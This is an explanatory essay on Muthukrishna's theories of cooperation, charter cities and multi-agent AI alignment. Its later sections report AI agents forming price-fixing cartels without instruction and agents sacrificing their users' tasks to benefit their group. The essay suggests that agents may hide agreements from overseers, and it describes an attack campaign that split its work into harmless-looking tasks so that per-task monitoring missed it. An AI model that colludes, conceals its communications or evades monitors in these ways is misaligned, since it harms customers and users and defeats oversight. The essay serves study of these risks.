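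He named no measure for cities as definite as PISA when he described the idea on Mindscape. Advocates of similar schemes usually look at whether people move in. Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World* (2018) describes the Seasteading Institute's plan for new societies in international waters, where successful models of government would attract residents and unsuccessful ones would fail. Migration is easy to count, but a city can also attract people with low taxes while its neighbours pay for the roads and hospitals its residents use.

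Muthukrishna told Mindscape that start-up cities might eventually lead to "programmable politics", but said he had no time to explain the idea and referred listeners to his book. The LSE podcast groups it with network states, which are online communities that hope to acquire territory and recognition, and with blockchains, which are shared records that no single member controls. In such schemes, a community generally writes a rule as software, for example one that releases money from a common fund after a vote. Members can see the result, and other communities can copy or change the code. The software could replace an official who might take a bribe to release the money, but it could not verify that a contractor had built the road the money was meant for, or stop people from buying votes.

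### What charter cities have shown so far

Charter cities, which the economist Paul Romer popularized in a 2009 talk, are the closest existing thing to start-up cities. A poor country sets aside land where better rules apply, hoping to attract people and businesses. Muthukrishna mentioned that several such projects are under way in Africa.

The record gives limited support for start-up cities. Hong Kong and Singapore grew rich, but they are well-known successes. Muthukrishna himself calls Silicon Valley a "graveyard of failure", and a fair test of start-up cities would also have to count the ones that failed. China's special economic zones are another well-known success, but *Reply to Moser on Innovative Governance* (Cato Unbound, 2018) doubts that other countries could repeat it without China's population and geography. Mark Lutter of the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes such projects,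 says many fail because they do not take local people seriously.

Patri Friedman called Próspera in Honduras "a real success case" in an interview with fDi Intelligence. He co-founded the Seasteading Institute and runs a fund that invests in new cities, so he has an interest in the idea, though his fund had no stake in Próspera. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind Próspera's special status in 2022, and the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024.

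The economist Lant Pritchett had described this kind of danger in the Cato Unbound debate. He argued that a country with good institutions does not need a charter city, and that one with bad institutions will plunder or undermine it. This is probably too simple, since many countries are badly governed in some respects and competent in others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we could redesign society from scratch?* made the related argument that good institutions consist of people, culture and stability, and that a new city has none of these. This objection is harder for Muthukrishna to answer, and it is very close to his own argument about Liberia. Estonia's schools could build on existing teachers and habits, whereas a city on empty land has to import its norms along with its residents.

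Local elites could also capture the experiment. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new authoritarian metropolises* objects that private start-up cities hand government to corporate boards rather than voters, although it defends new settlements as places to try out reforms. Muthukrishna's theory gives a further reason to worry. A city that sets its own low taxes but still relies on the national army and courts is like the breakaway group in his model with Schnell, because its founders would be cooperating well with each other at the country's expense.

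The same founders may also decide which results to publish and which rules to call a success. A bad experiment ends on its own only if the people it harms can vote or afford to leave. For most of a century, southern American states used their autonomy to keep Black citizens from voting, and it took federal law to stop them.

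## New technology and cooperation among AI agents

Muthukrishna's proposals assume that people will cooperate on a large scale only while they benefit from it. In *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), he argues that energy and technology largely determine when they do. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Michael Muthukrishna* (2024), a public conversation in Sydney, he explained that energy limits what a society can do, and that there is a limit to how efficiently people can use it. Within those limits, according to his law of cooperation, people look for the group that gives them the highest return. For example, a founder would like to own a whole company, but takes on investors and staff because a share of a bigger business is worth more.

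A new technology can move this balance either way. In an invented example, one person working alone produces 10 units, ten people together produce 200 and a hundred produce 1,500. Split equally, that is 10, 20 and 15 units per person, so people prefer groups of ten. If a new source of energy doubles the hundred's output, each gets 30 and the larger group becomes the better choice. If new software instead lets one person produce 25 alone, people have less reason to cooperate with anyone. The example leaves out free-riding, which can undermine cooperation even in a group that everyone wants to join.

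### Scarcity and zero-sum thinking

When the energy ceiling falls, Muthukrishna expects people to retreat to friends, family, ethnic group and religion, and to see gains as zero-sum. In a growing economy, a neighbour's busy coffee shop is a sign that you could open one too. But if the economy is stagnant, the neighbour has taken the customers, and you may be tempted to burn the shop down.

He thinks the ceiling is already falling. On Mindscape he said that one barrel of oil was enough to find another 1,000 in 1919, but only five by 2010. The surplus left for other uses fell much less sharply, from 99.9 per cent of the oil found to 80 per cent. But a further drop from five barrels to two would cut it to 50 per cent, so he may still be right to worry about what comes next.

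Muthukrishna dates the change to around the oil crises of the 1970s, when Americans' chance of doing better than their parents fell to about even. Robert Antonucci, a listener, objected in a comment on the episode that mean income per person had kept growing, by 150 per cent on official figures, while the median flattened because wealth became more concentrated. If he is right, many people experienced scarcity while the economy was still growing, and more energy alone would not help them much. Muthukrishna's theory can account for part of this objection, since he says that perceived scarcity alone can set groups against each other.

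The link between zero-sum conditions and conflict has independent support. In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) draw on decades of research to argue that relations between groups can turn hostile when their interests are opposed and people feel threatened. This does not establish Muthukrishna's earlier claim that falling energy returns lead to zero-sum conditions.

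Scarcity can also discourage exploitation. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Niklasson (2026) simulated small computer programs that could copy themselves and steal from one another. When resources were scarce, stealing could become self-limiting, because it destroyed shared energy that programs needed to run and reproduce. This suggests that the effect of scarcity depends partly on whether thief and victim rely on the same supply. The simulation does not refute Muthukrishna, because a person who robs a neighbour rarely suffers as directly as these programs did.

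### What he expects from the internet and AI

Easier communication changes which groups are worth joining. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Embracing the Future of Humanity with Art & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Muthukrishna said the internet had "empowered cooperation" by helping people with unusual interests find one another. The examples he gave in Sydney included gay people in small villages, patients with rare diseases and believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. He thinks the internet both spreads ideas worldwide and sorts people into new tribes, and he doubts anyone can say in general whether it is good or bad.

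Muthukrishna calls AI a "fourth line of information", after genes, culture and a lifetime of experience. It can search the record of human culture and recombine what it finds. People could use it to learn what has worked for others like them, whereas most studies describe only the average person. But he warns that if everyone learns from similar systems, they may lose some of the cultural diversity that innovation needs. Similar advice can also help people coordinate, as when a husband and wife both consult an AI therapist. He would like different agents to be tuned to different people, which would protect diversity but presumably reduce coordination.

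He was more worried about who owns AI. When an audience member asked whether it matters that AI's benefits go to a small group of wealthy people, he called it "a massive problem". He said that if a few people own AI and it drives other businesses out, everyone else could end up in something like serfdom. This resembles the case in which one person can produce more alone than in any group, since the owners would have little need for others' cooperation.

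He again argued hardest for a land value tax, though he called it one of several remedies. It seems poorly matched to the problem, because it is designed not to tax what people create, such as businesses and patents. An AI company's wealth is mostly in software, chips and the business built on them, so replacing income tax with a land tax might lower its tax bill.

Muthukrishna has a stake in the AI industry. LSE lists him as Chief Science Advisor at the AI startup Electric Twin and founder of the London School of Artificial Intelligence.

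### When every agent does its job

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, negotiating or writing code. Muthukrishna and Sydney Levine, a psychologist at New York University and part-time visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, are studying how such agents could cooperate without harming others. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), published by the Centre for Human Progress, which Muthukrishna founded, describes their plans.

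Much AI safety research is about whether a single agent does what its user intended without causing harm. Levine and Muthukrishna focus on multi-agent alignment, which is about whether many agents serving different people produce outcomes that are good for those people and safe for everyone else. Agents that are each aligned on their own can still produce bad outcomes together if they collude or fail to coordinate.

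A bank run is a coordination failure. If a thousand customers tell their agents to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, the agents may all obey perfectly and together ruin a sound bank. Nearly all the customers lose, and they would welcome a rule that prevented the run.

Collusion, by contrast, benefits those who take part. Suppose two sellers have a product that costs 5 to make. They compete the price down to 6, sell to 50 customers each and earn 50 each. Their agents then agree to charge 9. Twenty of the hundred customers drop out, but each seller now earns 4 on each of 40 sales, or 160. Both agents have served their users well at the buyers' expense, so neither seller has a reason to complain, and the pressure to stop has to come from outside. The remedies can also conflict, because a channel that lets agents avoid a bank run may let them fix prices.

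The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* adds conflict to these two, meaning that agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion as "cooperative behavior that is undesired" and acknowledges that harmful collusion is hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. The definition doesn't specify whose wishes count, and Muthukrishna's definition of corruption has the same gap.

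Monitoring agents one at a time can also miss a danger in their combined work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. The attackers split their operation into small tasks, many of which looked harmless on their own.

### Borrowing from human societies

Levine and Muthukrishna plan to measure how reliably today's AI agents reason about rules and agreements. They will then use larger and more lifelike simulations than most earlier work to test which mechanisms from human societies help populations of agents cooperate. They have not yet reported results.

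The project takes two of its lessons from the 2021 review by Henrich and Muthukrishna. Cooperation is easier to sustain when others can see defection and respond to it, and somebody usually has to give something up to respond. Sanctions can sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones. For example, a cartel can maintain an agreed price by punishing members who undercut it. The project will therefore not assume that a lasting norm is a good one.

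The project will therefore judge agents' norms against explicit standards of fairness. One candidate is contractualism, a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what the people affected could agree to. The price of 9 would probably fail this standard, because the buyers would have good reason to reject it. Such a standard gives a reason to consider the interests of people outside the deal, which the evolutionary theory of corruption does not. It does not settle every case, however. A union's wage agreement may also raise prices for customers who had no say, and philosophers disagree about when those customers have a fair complaint.

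Another standard is the question "What if everybody did that?" In a 2020 study, Levine and her colleagues found that even young children made moral judgments consistent with it. One boat that takes extra fish does little harm, but a whole fleet doing so can deplete the stock. The question suits AI agents particularly well because, when a company runs a million copies of one model, a choice that one copy makes may be the choice that nearly all of them make.

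That would require agents to judge consistently, and current models do so only partly. Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgment in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. At that rate, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent running the same model could disagree in about one case in five about whether a deal was fair, only because they had read the terms in different orders. A negotiator might also learn which order of terms works best.

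### How agents have behaved so far

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), which acknowledges useful discussions with Muthukrishna, reports an early experiment that drew directly on cultural evolution. Generations of language-model agents played a donor game, in which one player can give up resources so that another receives more. Cooperation varied greatly between the three models tested, and letting agents give up resources to punish others helped only one of them. Those models are now long out of date, so the result mainly shows that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

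Agents can collude without being told to. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages and said that agents could stay silent. Cartels formed anyway, with every model tested. But a market with three sellers, private messages and repeated rounds is close to ideal for a cartel. The experiment shows that agents will fix prices when it is easy, but provides little evidence of how often they would succeed among hundreds of changing rivals.

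i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases documented by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which other agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit their group. If the agents worked for different people, this sacrifice would harm a user who wanted the task done, and the agent would resemble an official who is generous to colleagues with public money.

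In separate research, Chris Adami and a colleague at Michigan State University studied whether AI agents could make people more cooperative. They modelled human players in a public goods game and replaced some of the players' neighbours with AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, they ran each condition 100 times and examined behaviour after 10,000 generations. One policy required the AI to always cooperate.

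In the five-player game with doubled contributions, an AI that always contributes makes everyone richer, but a selfish person still gets back only 0.4 of each unit he puts in, so he keeps his money. If two AI players copy whatever he does, each unit he contributes puts three into the pool and returns 1.2 to him, so he profits by contributing. Copying was also the policy that made cooperation easier in the simulations. It might be hard to introduce, because somebody has to own the copying agents and accept their losses when the person they copy is selfish.

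The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise proposes changing the interaction rather than the agents' goals. In an open market, agents will not all receive the same moral instructions, and those under strong pressure to maximise their own payoff may not follow an instruction to sacrifice it. The post introduces CoopEval, a comparison of four mechanisms intended to make cooperation rational. As a simple illustration, a free-rider in the five-player game gains 6 by holding back, so he would do better to contribute if holding back meant losing a deposit of 7.

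In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues also argue that individually aligned agents can produce unsafe results when they share finite resources. Muthukrishna would presumably agree, but his account of Liberia suggests that rules fail without supporting norms. Norms may matter less among AI agents, since software can automatically confiscate an agent's deposit even if the agent has no respect for the law. They would still matter wherever software cannot verify that an agent has kept its word.

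### Kin, reputation and punishment among copies

The evidence on mechanisms of human cooperation comes from people, so how they would work among AI agents is largely inference. Kin selection has no direct counterpart because agents have no families, but they do have copies, which could make group loyalty easier to select for. In Henrich and Muthukrishna's condition for competition between groups, a sacrifice spreads more easily when *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, is high. If each company ran near-identical agents, *F* might be 0.9, far above the Kenyan figures, and a sacrifice could spread even if the group gained only a little more than a ninth of what the agent gave up. This would require companies to keep replicating the most profitable agents, which seems likely enough. The agents would then cooperate within their own company's fleet, and that cooperation could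 harm customers.

Reputation constrains AI agents less than villagers, because an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* recommends standard agent IDs, model registries, continuous monitoring and tests for collusion. IDs would make a bad record harder to escape, but someone would have to decide whether the record belongs to the agent, the model or the user. An honest customer should not suffer because a stranger used the same model to cheat.

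Punishment might become much less burdensome. Centre for Human Progress notes that who bears the burden among AI agents depends on how people design them. If an agent can block a cheat without any loss to itself, the second-order free-riding that weakens human groups, in which members leave punishment to others, disappears. But a cartel could use the same ability to discipline a seller for cutting prices. Agents that lose nothing by punishing also have one less reason to avoid punishing the innocent, and in Freidin and colleagues' bribery experiment the harm came where officials could fine people who had contributed fully.

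A central authority could decide which punishments to allow, but it might be corrupted. The bribery game had human players, but if its results also apply to AI, an agent that polices a market could accept payment to ignore a cartel. A marketplace that polices its own sellers might ignore one even without a bribe, because it could earn more when they collude. If the marketplace in the earlier example takes 5 per cent of sales, it earns 30 when the sellers compete (100 sales at 6) and 36 when they collude (80 sales at 9). An outside regulator would not share in that gain, but it would need access to the agents' messages, and agents may learn to hide their agreements from anyone who reads them.
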